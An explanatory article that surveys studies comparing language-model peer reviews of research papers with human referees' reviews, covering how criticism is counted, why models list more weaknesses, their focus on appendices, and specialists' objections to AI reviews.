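# Why language models criticize research papers more than human reviewers do, and how this biases automated evaluation

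## What a peer review contains and how its criticism is measured

In peer review, independent experts, called reviewers or referees, read a research paper and advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it. Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that most reviewers work without pay, and many are graduate students, postdoctoral researchers or junior professors. There are too few reviewers. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and had to triple its reviewing committee to 28,000 people.

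Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, can now write such reviews too. They usually list more weaknesses than a human referee does, and at greater length. The same reviews often give generous scores, so a longer list of weaknesses doesn't necessarily mean a harsher judgment. Comparing LLMs with human referees therefore requires knowing what a review contains and how researchers count the criticism in it.

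### The parts of a review

Much of the evidence comes from machine learning because several of its large conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, make many of their reviews public. NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* describe a typical form. The referee first writes a neutral summary that the authors should be able to agree with. The referee then describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses, covering its quality, clarity, significance and originality, and marks each of these four from 1 to 4. Next, the referee asks the authors questions, ideally three to five, whose answers could change the referee's opinion. Finally, the referee gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), which also serves as a recommendation, and a confidence score from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolutely certain). Scales change from year to year. NeurIPS used a ten-point scale in 2021,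 so a "6" in one study may mean something quite different from a "6" in another. Journal reviews tend to be less structured, often just free text and a recommendation.

A conference paper normally gets reviews from three or more referees. The authors reply to the reviews, and the referees discuss the paper. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of submissions, then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision to more senior chairs. At a journal, an editor does this job.

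Referees are supposed to weigh faults as well as find them. In its 2026 instructions, ICML asks them to judge the severity of each issue and to put major problems ahead of minor ones that the authors could easily fix. Severity means how much a fault matters to the paper's main claims. It depends partly on field norms, meaning what specialists in a subfield accept as normal practice. NeurIPS, for example, tells referees in its 2026 guidelines not to penalize a theory paper for lacking experiments, so a complaint that such a paper has none would be accurate but still a poor criticism.

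### How an LLM reviewer works

An LLM reviewer is a large language model, alone or inside a multi-step system, that reads a paper and writes a review of it. The simplest version needs one prompt and typically produces a score and a written justification. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, tested five models this way on 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. They converted each PDF to text, cut it off at 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and put it into one of two prompt templates. The "lazy" template left the structure of the review up to the model, while the other specified the conference's review form and rating scale.

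Other review systems are more elaborate. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) distinguishes systems that rely on prompts from three other kinds: models trained further on expert reviews, systems that split the work among several cooperating models, and models tuned by reinforcement learning, which rewards better reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues built a complicated system for AAAI's 2026 conference, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). It examines a paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model can run Python code to test the paper's mathematics during the evaluation and correctness stages, and can search the web for earlier work during the significance stage. The system then drafts a review, checks it for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revises it.

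Some LLM reviewers also see more material than a busy human would. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, gave theirs access to supplementary files, figures and the submitted source code, whereas NeurIPS does not require its human reviewers to open the supplementary material. The extra material gives a model more places to find fault, regardless of how critical it tends to be.

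The same model can therefore review differently depending on its prompt and tools, and a result from one setup may not hold for another. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 in two setups. One gave it only the manuscript and the guidelines that paid human reviewers had received. The other gave it a purpose-built prompt and web search, which it used about twelve times per review.

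People put these reviews to four main uses, and surplus criticism matters differently in each:

- Authors get advice on a draft before they submit it. Kim and colleagues run a public service for this. A surplus of small complaints costs such authors some reading time and little else.
- A committee gets an extra review, as at AAAI's 2026 conference, where each AI review carried no score and replaced no human referee.
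- A score stands in for human judgment. Developers often tune for this by measuring how far the model's scores fall from human scores for the same papers, as *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) does.
- An LLM reviewer grades papers that other AI systems have written.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, combine the last two. Their AI Scientist produces machine-learning papers, from idea to finished manuscript, and their Automated Reviewer grades them. The reviewer writes five reviews of each paper under NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as area chair and makes a decision. The researchers first compared its decisions with real ones from ICLR. They then used it to compare versions of the AI Scientist and found that newer underlying models wrote better papers. Because that finding is based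 on the reviewer's grades, any bias in the reviewer carries over into it.

### Turning free text into countable items

"This review is very critical" is hard to measure. Kim and colleagues therefore work with the review item, a single criticism directed at one specific aspect of a paper. Human referees often mark where one point ends and the next begins, with bullets, a "First" and "Second", or a new paragraph, and the researchers split the human reviews by hand along those lines. Take this invented paragraph:

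> The authors test their method on only two datasets, both small. They also leave the strongest earlier system out of the comparison, so the improvement may not be real. The axis labels in the third figure are too small to read.

It contains three items:

1. The datasets are too few and too small.
2. The comparison omits the strongest earlier system.
3. The axis labels in the third figure are illegible.

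Splitting the text more finely could separate "too few" from "too small" and give four items, so counts from two studies are comparable only if both split text the same way.

Kim and colleagues had forty-five scientists rate individual items in a fixed order. The scientists first judged whether the criticism was correct and clearly put. If it was, they rated it as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they then judged whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. The complaint about axis labels would probably pass as correct and marginally significant, the level that Kim and colleagues reserve for things like typos and style. A simple count of items would give it the same weight as the missing comparison, which could be reason enough to reject the paper.

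Expert evaluation takes a lot of time (469 hours in this exercise), so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other texts, in this case reviews. Żurawicki and colleagues use one to match the weaknesses in a model's review to those in the human reviews. These judges also make mistakes. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) inserted contradictions into published papers and asked OpenAI's o3 model whether each review had caught the one in its paper. In a preliminary check on unaltered papers, which had no inserted contradiction to catch, o3 almost never credited a review with catching one. But it recognized only 86.8% of the genuine catches, so its counts are somewhat low.

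### Three ways to be more critical

Excess criticism, as the term is used here, is criticism beyond what human reviewers of comparable papers give. The extra criticism may be perfectly correct. It can take the form of more items, of higher stated severity, or of a harsher verdict, and these need not go together. Suppose a human referee and three LLM reviewers read the same paper (the numbers are invented):

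| Review | Items | Items it describes as serious | Score, 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human referee | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| LLM reviewer A | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| LLM reviewer B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| LLM reviewer C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reviewer A makes three times as many criticisms as the human but gives the highest score of the four. Giving higher scores than human reviewers do is called leniency, so a reviewer can be lenient and still criticize more. Reviewer B raises no more points than the human and gives the same score, but treats every point as serious. Reviewer C makes only one objection and rejects the paper outright.

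A study that compares only scores would find nothing unusual about B, and one that only counts items would single out A as harsh. Kim and colleagues similarly object to score comparisons because two reviews can make the same recommendation while naming entirely different problems.

Stated severity is also distinct from how much a fault really matters. Teo and colleagues try to measure how much a fault matters directly. A language model maps each paper as a network of linked claims, evidence and methods, and an inserted contradiction counts as more severe the fewer links separate it from a main claim. Because experimenters insert planted flaws like these themselves, to test whether a reviewer finds them, they know in advance what is wrong and roughly how bad it is. For real papers, where no one has this knowledge in advance, most studies rely on what human referees wrote.

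### Why human reviews are an imperfect standard

A study's human baseline is the set of human reviews it compares with its model reviews. The baseline may come from one referee or a whole panel. Three referees together usually raise more distinct points than any one of them, so an LLM reviewer that looks excessively critical compared with a single referee can look ordinary compared with a panel.

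The larger problem is that human referees disagree a great deal. NeurIPS measured this twice, in 2014 and 2021, by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second and compares the two.

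| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted (including withdrawals) | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The two committees disagreed on 23% of papers, which is better than chance, but not by a comfortable margin. Because most papers are rejected, two committees that accepted papers at random, at the 2021 rate, would have disagreed on only 35.1% of them. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other would have rejected about half, compared with 77% by chance.

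Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs of the disputed papers why the committees' decisions had differed. In 48% of the answers, the chairs said that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement; one committee may have been more willing to overlook its limitations. In other cases, experts disagreed about how severe the limitations were, or one committee had found a significant problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Human panels therefore differ in which faults they find and how much weight they give them, and a comparison with models would ideally cover both.

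Cortes and Lawrence put a number on the subjective part. They modelled each score as

score = quality of the paper + habitual generosity of the referee + this referee's own view of this paper

where "quality" means only the part of the score that all referees of a paper share. The fitted variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With the referee's general generosity removed, shared quality accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the remaining variation. The other half is personal opinion. The two authors also warn against treating agreement as the goal, since committees that picked papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly and be wrong.

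Journals do no better. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an older experiment that resubmitted published papers to the journals that had printed them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmission. Nine of the papers went on to review, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws", although they had accepted the same papers before.

Recent peer reviews can no longer be assumed to be written by humans. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analyses 75,800 reviews of ICLR 2026 papers, 21% of which a detector had labelled as AI-generated. Bans do not fully prevent this. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a survey conducted after ICML 2026 in which 22.5% of the responding reviewers under a no-LLM policy admitted to having used an LLM. Model-written text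 in the human baseline will tend to make models look more like people than they are, so reviews from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 are the safer comparison.

### Four measures

Precision is the share of a reviewer's items that are good by some stated standard. Recall is the share of a reference set of faults, usually ones that humans raised or experimenters planted, that the reviewer also raises. Suppose an LLM reviewer lists ten items, a human panel lists eight, and four are common to both. Recall against the panel is four out of eight, or 50%. If "good" means that a human also raised the point, precision is 40%. If an expert instead reads the ten items and finds nine of them correct, precision for the same review is 90%. Because human panels miss many faults, we can learn little about the model from the gap between those two precision figures until we know what the other six items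 were.

Sensitivity and specificity apply to whole papers. Sensitivity is the share of flawed papers that a reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of sound papers that it does not flag. They have to be read together, because a reviewer that finds a serious flaw in every paper has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of zero, and its verdicts don't help identify which papers are flawed.

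## How many weaknesses models and people list

Most models that researchers have studied list more weaknesses per review than a human referee does, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how the researchers counted.

### Counts for five models

The fullest count comes from Żurawicki and colleagues, who took 100 papers from each of ICLR and NeurIPS for every year from 2021 to 2025, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Five models reviewed all 1,000 papers under both prompt templates. One of them, OpenReviewer, also reviewed each paper under its original training prompt, for a total of 11,000 reviews. OpenReviewer is a small model that its developers trained further on real reviews. The other four are general-purpose models: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, and the much smaller Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5.

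The researchers counted review points only for the 200 papers from 2025, which the models were least likely to have seen in training. These papers had 804 human reviews. A small language model split each review into self-contained points, keeping the reviewer's wording, and sorted them into strengths and weaknesses. The model-written reviews in this count used the more detailed of the two templates.

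| Reviewer | Weaknesses per review | Strengths per review | Weaknesses as a share of all points | Length in tokens (here roughly words), 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.58 | 3.74 | 60% | 532 |
| GPT-5 | 10.22 | 7.71 | 57% | 1,449 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.06 | 6.66 | 51% | 898 |
| Qwen3.5 | 6.93 | 6.08 | 53% | 1,120 |
| OpenReviewer | 6.25 | 4.03 | 61% | 678 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.33 | 5.19 | 45% | 637 |

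Four of the five models list more weaknesses than the average referee. DeepSeek-V3 lists about a fifth fewer, although its reviews are longer overall.

Human reviewers vary widely around these averages. The median human review lists four weaknesses, but some list none and one lists forty. GPT-5 varies less and writes a long list for nearly every paper. OpenReviewer varies the most. Its typical list is no longer than a human's, but a few very long lists raise its average.

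The researchers used different rules to split human and model reviews into separate points, which could have inflated the gap. For human reviews, they told the splitting model to keep a claim together with its supporting reasoning and to separate two points only if they were truly independent, which may have lowered the human count. For model reviews, they told it only to split the text by logical argument. But if this looser rule had produced most of GPT-5's surplus, GPT-5's points should be shorter than human ones. They are longer, at about 255 characters each, compared with about 172 for human points.

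### Why the same study also gives a ratio of 2.90

Żurawicki and colleagues also write that GPT-5 lists nearly three times as many weaknesses as humans, a ratio of 2.90. Yet 10.22 divided by 5.58 is only 1.83. Both figures are correct, but they average in a different order:

- The 1.83 is a ratio of averages: GPT-5's average count divided by the human average.
- The 2.90 is an average of ratios. For each human review, the researchers divided GPT-5's count by the human count for the same paper, and then averaged the results.

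Suppose GPT-5 lists ten weaknesses for each of two papers, while the referee lists two for the first paper and ten for the second. The ratios of GPT-5's count to the referee's are 5 and 1, which average to 3. But GPT-5 has listed 20 weaknesses and the referee 12, which is 1.67 times as many. A very short human review produces a very large ratio that a long one can't cancel out, and a quarter of the human reviews contain three weaknesses or fewer.

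An average of ratios can be misleading. DeepSeek-V3 lists fewer weaknesses than humans do, yet its average ratio is above 1, at 1.23. The median ratio, which is less sensitive to short reviews, is 1.00 for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.20 for GPT-5, so "about twice as many" is a fairer summary for GPT-5 than "nearly three times".

### Models list more strengths too

All five models also list more strengths than human referees do. GPT-5 lists 2.06 times as many strengths and 1.83 times as many weaknesses. Much of the extra criticism therefore comes from a general tendency to write more.

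Most models list fewer weaknesses per strength than human reviewers do. Żurawicki and colleagues calculated this ratio for each review and found an average of 1.76 for humans, 1.44 for GPT-5, 1.12 for Qwen3.5, 1.05 for Gemma 3 and 0.84 for DeepSeek-V3. Only OpenReviewer, at 1.85, was above the human average. The ratio also varies far less from paper to paper for the general-purpose models. It is nearly constant for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.25, compared with 1.73 for humans.

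The extra complaints still matter to an author, who has to deal with ten instead of five or six. But harshness alone doesn't explain them, because models also give more praise.

### A larger gap at ICLR 2026

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, found a much larger difference for the same model. They used GPT-5 and two open models, Llama 4 Scout and a large Qwen3 model, to review 50 ICLR 2026 submissions and 31 *Nature Communications* papers. GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 separate "concerns", 3.3 times the median of 11 in the human reviews.

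The researchers labelled each concern as a strength or a weakness, so these totals probably include praise. The closest figures from Żurawicki and colleagues are therefore their combined totals for strengths and weaknesses, 17.9 for GPT-5 and 9.3 for humans. The two human totals are fairly close, but one GPT-5 total is double the other.

GPT-5's reviews had also grown longer, averaging 3,447 words at ICLR against 454 for the human reviews. Fichtl and colleagues had the models write each field of the ICLR review form in a separate step, which gives a model several chances to be thorough. For *Nature Communications*, the models wrote a single free-form report, and GPT-5's averaged 1,306 words against 550 for humans. GPT-5 thus wrote 7.6 times as much as a human referee in one setting and 2.4 times as much in the other, so neither ratio can be assumed to hold for other review systems.

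The models in the two studies also read different versions of the manuscripts. Żurawicki and colleagues acknowledge that their papers may include revisions made after review, so some faults the referees raised may already have been fixed. Fichtl and colleagues collected the versions the referees had seen. This could explain some of the difference in GPT-5's counts, though the length of the reviews looks like the bigger factor.

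### An earlier study that found the opposite

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, reached the opposite conclusion with older models. They collected 1,683 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with 6,495 human reviews, keeping only papers whose referees largely agreed on the score, and sorted the papers into good, borderline and weak. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 then reviewed them.

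Instead of counting criticisms, the researchers counted "entities" in each section of a review. These are the average numbers in the weaknesses sections for ICLR 2025:

| Reviewer | Good papers | Borderline papers | Weak papers | Change from good to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 9.12 | 11.20 | 13.68 | +50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.70 | 3.87 | 3.91 | +5.7% |

GPT-4o's weaknesses sections contained 59.42% fewer entities than human reviewers' sections for good papers and 71.45% fewer for weak papers. Its strengths sections contained more entities than the human ones, averaging 7.28 for weak papers, about twice the human average of 3.47. The other models mostly followed the same pattern for weaknesses, although Li and colleagues note that some occasionally exceeded the human count.

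An entity here is a technical term. Extraction software reads the text and marks each mention of a task, method, metric, dataset or other scientific concept. The count therefore measures how much technical vocabulary a section contains, which is not the same as how many complaints it makes. Compare two invented criticisms:

> The evaluation is narrow, the writing is unclear, and the contribution seems small.

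> The paper should compare its retriever with BM25 and DPR on Natural Questions, and report recall as well as accuracy.

The first example contains three review items and hardly any technical terms. The second contains one item, or two at most, but names several methods and metrics and a dataset. A reviewer who writes like the first example would have a high item count and a low entity count.

The difference in measures could therefore produce the reversal by itself, but the models also seem to have changed. Żurawicki and colleagues directly counted the review items of DeepSeek-V3, which dates from about the same time as GPT-4o and the four models studied with it. Like GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 lists fewer weaknesses and more strengths than humans do. Counted the same way, GPT-5 lists far more weaknesses than humans do.

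A cruder check on technical content gives a similar result. Żurawicki and colleagues found that 43% of human reviews engage with a paper's mathematics, for instance by discussing a particular equation or theorem, compared with 29% of DeepSeek-V3's reviews and 76% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's longer lists therefore probably don't consist only of vague complaints, and it might well score higher than human referees on an entity count too.

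The models' age doesn't fully explain the difference, however. Gemma 3 is only slightly newer than DeepSeek-V3 and much smaller, yet it lists more weaknesses than humans do. The prompts also differed. Li and colleagues asked for one compact structured answer, with a single field for reasons to reject the paper. The models they tested also fell much further short of humans than DeepSeek-V3 did, with 59% to 71% fewer entities compared with 22% fewer items. Newer models probably account for most of the change in direction, and counting entities probably makes the older models' shortfall look bigger than it was. This is an inference, because neither team applied its measure to the other's reviews.

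The finding that GPT-4o barely adjusts its criticism to a paper's quality also applies less well to GPT-5. In the counts by Żurawicki and colleagues, human referees list 13% more weaknesses for rejected papers than for accepted ones, and GPT-5 lists 9% more. DeepSeek-V3 lists only 1% more, and Qwen3.5 lists slightly fewer. These differences are much smaller than the 50% in the entity study, partly because that study compared papers from the extremes of the score range.

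### One referee or a whole panel

All the comparisons so far set one model review against one human review. Next to a whole panel, a model looks much less critical.

The 200 papers from 2025 had about four human reviews each. At 5.58 weaknesses per review, a panel lists about 22, more than twice as many as GPT-5. Some of these are repeats. Fichtl and colleagues found that a human review at ICLR covered about 27% of the weaknesses that the paper's other referees had raised. Four referees form six pairs, so if every pair overlapped by 27% of a review, the panel would still have at least

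(4 − 6 × 0.27) × 5.58 ≈ 13

different weaknesses, compared with GPT-5's ten. This is only a rough estimate because the overlap figure comes from a different set of papers. It does suggest that GPT-5, in this setup, is more critical than a typical referee and somewhat less critical than a panel.

In the setup that Fichtl and colleagues used, GPT-5 by itself lists 36 concerns, about as many as three or four human referees combined. At 11 concerns each, the referees would list 33 to 44 in total, counting repeats.

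The right comparison depends on how the model review is used. If a conference adds it to the usual human reviews, the natural comparison is with a single referee, and authors receive one unusually long review. If it replaces the whole panel, the natural comparison is with the panel, and most of the surplus in listed weaknesses disappears.

The count also depends on how many items the researchers allow the model to list. In Kim and colleagues' study of Nature-family papers, human reviews averaged 8.8 items and AI reviews averaged 4.2, because the researchers had told the AI reviewers to list at most five. The human reviews had no limit, and the longest contained 72 items.

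### Machine-written text in the human reviews

Some recent human reviews contain machine-written text, which should make the measured gap between models and people smaller than the real one. Fichtl and colleagues cite an estimate that between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text at major venues shows signs of LLM use. Żurawicki and colleagues find that human reviews at ICLR have become harder to read. The average score on a standard readability scale, where higher means easier, fell from 42.4 before the 2024 conference to 35.8 from then on. GPT-5's reviews score 21.3.

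A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a fifth of the human reviews were really written by a model that lists 10.22 weaknesses, as GPT-5 does. For the overall average to be 5.58, the genuine human reviews would have to average *h* weaknesses, where

0.8 × *h* + 0.2 × 10.22 = 5.58

This gives *h* ≈ 4.4, and GPT-5's lead over real people would be 2.3 to 1 instead of 1.83 to 1.

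That correction is probably too large for the 2025 counts. Referees wrote those reviews before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so any who used AI used earlier models. If those models behaved like DeepSeek-V3, which lists fewer weaknesses than people do, they would have lowered the human average and made the gap look slightly too wide. Human reviews at ICLR also did not get longer, averaging 538 tokens before the 2024 conference and 515 from then on. The concern is more serious for ICLR 2026, whose referees could use GPT-5 itself.

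### What is established for which models

The surplus is best established for GPT-5, where two teams found it with different papers, prompts and ways of splitting the text. The evidence for other models is thinner:

| Models | Compared with one human review | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.8 times as many weaknesses; 3.3 times as many concerns | Żurawicki and colleagues; Fichtl and colleagues |
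| Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 | About a quarter more weaknesses | Żurawicki and colleagues |
| OpenReviewer | Typically the same number, with a few very long lists | Żurawicki and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About a fifth fewer weaknesses | Żurawicki and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 59% to 71% fewer technical terms in the weaknesses section | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro | Fewer items, but only because of the limit of five | Kim and colleagues |

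For somewhat newer models, there is better evidence about what they criticize than about how much. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR 2026 papers, then compared the themes of the weaknesses they listed with those in the human reviews. The models complained more often about missing comparisons with earlier methods, while people complained more often about computing costs. This difference in emphasis could exist even if models and people listed the same number of weaknesses.

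## The view that models do not separate minor faults from major ones

One explanation for models' longer lists of criticisms is that models find faults easily but are poor at judging which ones matter. A human referee who spots a mismatched number in a supplementary table may decide that it changes nothing and leave it out. A model reports it, sometimes as prominently as a flaw in the main experiment. If this view is right, specialists who read the reviews should find that most of the extra criticisms are true but unimportant.

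### Criticism drawn from appendices

A conference paper has a main body with a page limit and, usually, an appendix without one. Authors use the appendix for proofs, extra tables and details such as the settings of each training run. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) measured how much of a review's criticism comes from this material.

The researchers took 200 papers each from ICLR 2027 and three 2026 conferences on language technology (ACL, EMNLP and COLM). Every paper had an appendix of at least 15 pages. The reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers removed the authors' names and turned off web search. Their two-sentence prompt, similar to one a busy referee might write, named the conference and asked for a review in its style.

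In a second step, each model received the paper and its own review again. For each weakness, it named up to two sections that the point was based on, or none if the point was general. Ghosh and colleagues called a weakness appendix-related if any of its support came from the appendix. About half or more of the weaknesses met this definition for every model and conference.

The human baseline consists of one randomly chosen review for each of 800 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2024, when few referees were likely to have had much help from AI. GPT-6.1 Sol traced the weaknesses in these reviews. The table compares them with the model reviews of the ICLR 2027 papers, and the last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

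| Share of weaknesses | Models, ICLR 2027 | Human referees, ICLR 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix-related | 62.0% | 8.4% |
| Resting on the appendix alone | 14.2% | 4.4% |
| Resting on both appendix and main body | 47.8% | 4.0% |

All 200 model reviews in this comparison contained at least one appendix-related weakness, whereas only 159 of the 800 human reviews did.

The focus on appendix-related weaknesses seems to be new. When the researchers ran GPT-5 through the same steps, fewer than 30% of the weaknesses it listed were appendix-related, compared with roughly 60% to 70% for the two newer OpenAI models. It also doesn't depend on how the model receives the paper. GPT-6 Astra reviewed 100 of the ICLR submissions through the ordinary chat website, through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and through direct requests containing either the PDF or its extracted text. In all four cases, more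 than half of the weaknesses it listed were appendix-related.

Reviews posted by human referees have started to look similar. Their appendix-related share stayed between 6% and 10.5% from ICLR 2021 to ICLR 2025. It rose to 11.3% for ICLR 2026 and 27.6% for ICLR 2027, whose referees wrote after the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that referees are passing on weaknesses that models found, though they note that the timing doesn't prove it. A rough calculation shows how much copying this would take. If referees' own weaknesses are still appendix-related 8.4% of the time, and copied ones 62.0% of the time, then the copied share *p* satisfies

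8.4 + *p* × (62.0 − 8.4) = 27.6

which gives *p* ≈ 0.36. More than a third of the weaknesses in those "human" reviews would have come from a model.

### How much of the surplus the appendix explains

Ghosh and colleagues propose that human referees treat the main body as the paper and the appendix as support for it, while models seem to weigh every line equally. An appendix is usually longer and less polished than the main body, so a reviewer who reads both with equal care will find more faults in the appendix. If a paper has a nine-page main body and a 15-page appendix, a reviewer who found faults equally often on every page would find 62.5% of them (15/24) in the appendix. The share would be higher if the appendix were less polished.

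That is almost exactly the measured 62.0%, but the two figures measure different things. The imaginary reviewer's 62.5% would consist of weaknesses that rest on the appendix alone, and the models' figure for those is only 14.2%. More than three quarters of the models' appendix-related weaknesses also involve the main body, and many of these are cross-checks between the two. For example, one review noted that an equation in the main text weights a term by a variable *T*, whereas two sections of the appendix give the weight as 1.0. The models therefore still favour the main body, but far less than people do.

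The appendix can't explain the whole surplus either, at least for GPT-5. Żurawicki and colleagues counted 10.2 weaknesses per review from GPT-5 and 5.6 from human referees. If as many as 30% of the weaknesses GPT-5 listed were appendix-related, that would be about 3.1 per review, compared with 0.5 for a human. The appendix would then account for 2.6 of the 4.6 extra weaknesses, and the other two would come from the main body. This estimate is rough because it combines two different sets of papers. For the newer models, the appendix could explain much more.

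The researchers also had GPT-6.1 Sol sort the appendix-related weaknesses by subject:

| Subject of appendix-related weaknesses | Models | Human referees |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | 54.0% | 35.7% |
| Results and analysis | 38.8% | 20.0% |
| Presentation | 2.1% | 32.2% |
| Core idea | 1.4% | 1.7% |

When human reviewers complain about presentation, they often say that the authors put something essential in the appendix. Models hardly ever object to this. They ask for repeated runs, significance tests and confidence intervals, or suggest another explanation for a result. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that models, unlike humans, rarely engage with a paper's core contribution when they criticize the appendix. Their own figures don't support this contrast, because human reviewers rarely do so either.

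The comparison also calls for caution because the human and model reviews cover different papers from different years. The human sample required an appendix of only ten pages, so the models probably had more appendix to criticize. Models did the tracing, and the researchers checked only a sample by hand. Most importantly for this view, nobody checked whether the criticisms were valid or how much they mattered, and Ghosh and colleagues did not look at scores. They measured where criticism comes from, which is at best a rough guide to its importance.

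### What specialists object to

Direct evidence on importance comes from the scientists who rated reviews of Nature-family papers for Kim and colleagues. Besides their ratings, the scientists could write comments in their own words. The researchers sorted 260 comments on the weaknesses of the AI reviews into 16 categories, some of which are combined here:

| Complaint about the AI review | Comments |
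|---|---|
| Ignores what the field accepts as normal | 54 |
| Too harsh, out of scope or unrealistic | 46 |
| Says something is missing when the paper has it | 37 |
| Repeats what the other AI reviewers said | 28 |
| Vague, wordy or without a usable recommendation | 24 |
| Trivial | 16 |
| Misunderstands a technical term | 13 |
| Makes too much of small mismatches between code and text | 9 |
| Relies on evidence published after the paper | 9 |
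| Criticizes a limitation that the authors had already admitted | 6 |
| Other errors in reading or quoting the paper, and one comment about figures | 18 |

Five of these categories concern how much weight a fault deserves: field norms, harshness, triviality, small mismatches and limitations already admitted. Together they contain 131 comments, almost exactly half. Only 16 comments call a criticism trivial outright. More often the scientist agrees with the model's description but thinks the point shouldn't count against the paper.

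For example, GPT-5.2 complained that outsiders couldn't reproduce the main measurement in a particle-physics paper from CERN, the European physics laboratory. The physicists had fitted a curve to their data, fixing some of its parameters at values from a simulation, and the paper neither listed those values nor released the full statistical model. The expert agreed that this information was missing but called the comment irrelevant, because CERN keeps such material internally and doesn't normally expect authors to publish it. The criticism was true, and reasonable by general standards of open science, but a specialist would have known not to make it, or at least not to treat it as a defect of this paper.

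The second example went wrong for a different reason. Claude Opus 4.5 said that a paper on future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in its climate models, which tend to underestimate fine-particle pollution, especially in heavily polluted regions. The expert replied that the paper did correct for it. Eight lines of the methods and an equation described how the authors had adjusted the modelled concentrations to match measurements from 2012 to 2017.

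This criticism was false, but it is little evidence that the model misjudges severity, because a missing correction would have been a serious fault. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to limited memory. Their AI reviewers read many files, and when the material exceeds what a model can hold at once, the system summarizes it and loses details. Better judgment of severity wouldn't fix that. The 37 comments of this kind are therefore evidence that models criticize too much, but not that they fail to separate minor faults from major ones.

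Even the comments about norms don't always show that the model was wrong about importance. In an ecology paper, the factors of interest explained between 5% and 36% of the variation in biodiversity, depending on the analysis. Claude Opus 4.5 considered this too weak a basis for global projections, which included species losses of up to 89%. The expert answered that 36% is impressive in ecology. The expert may well be right, but didn't address the 5% or whether relationships of that strength can support such large projections.

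Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of brain disorders relied on a gene-expression atlas made from healthy donors. The expert called this accurate but unconstructive, since the authors couldn't resolve it. But a limitation may weaken a conclusion even if nobody can remove it. Some of the experts were also unhappy with their field's norms. One conceded that a practice a model had criticized was "unfortunately, still common" in physics. Another wrote that machine-learning researchers no longer care as much about statistical rigor. In such cases, a model that ignores field norms may be raising a problem that specialists have learned to overlook.

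The comments are also a selective sample, since writing them was optional, and the experts knew which reviews came from AI. There is no matching tally for the human reviews, which may be too harsh just as often. In the overall ratings, by contrast, the same experts judged the models' correct criticisms more significant on average than the correct criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer. However, Kim and colleagues limited each model to five criticisms per paper, and a model that picks its five best points well could still add many poor ones without that limit.

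### Complaints from authors and referees

The computational biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, recalls seeing AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper. At many journals, authors must answer every point in writing, so even a trivial one adds work. Li adds that no existing study has tested AI reviews under that requirement. Authors surveyed at AAAI's 2026 conference ranked nitpicking among the three worst features of AI reviews, even though they didn't have to reply point by point.

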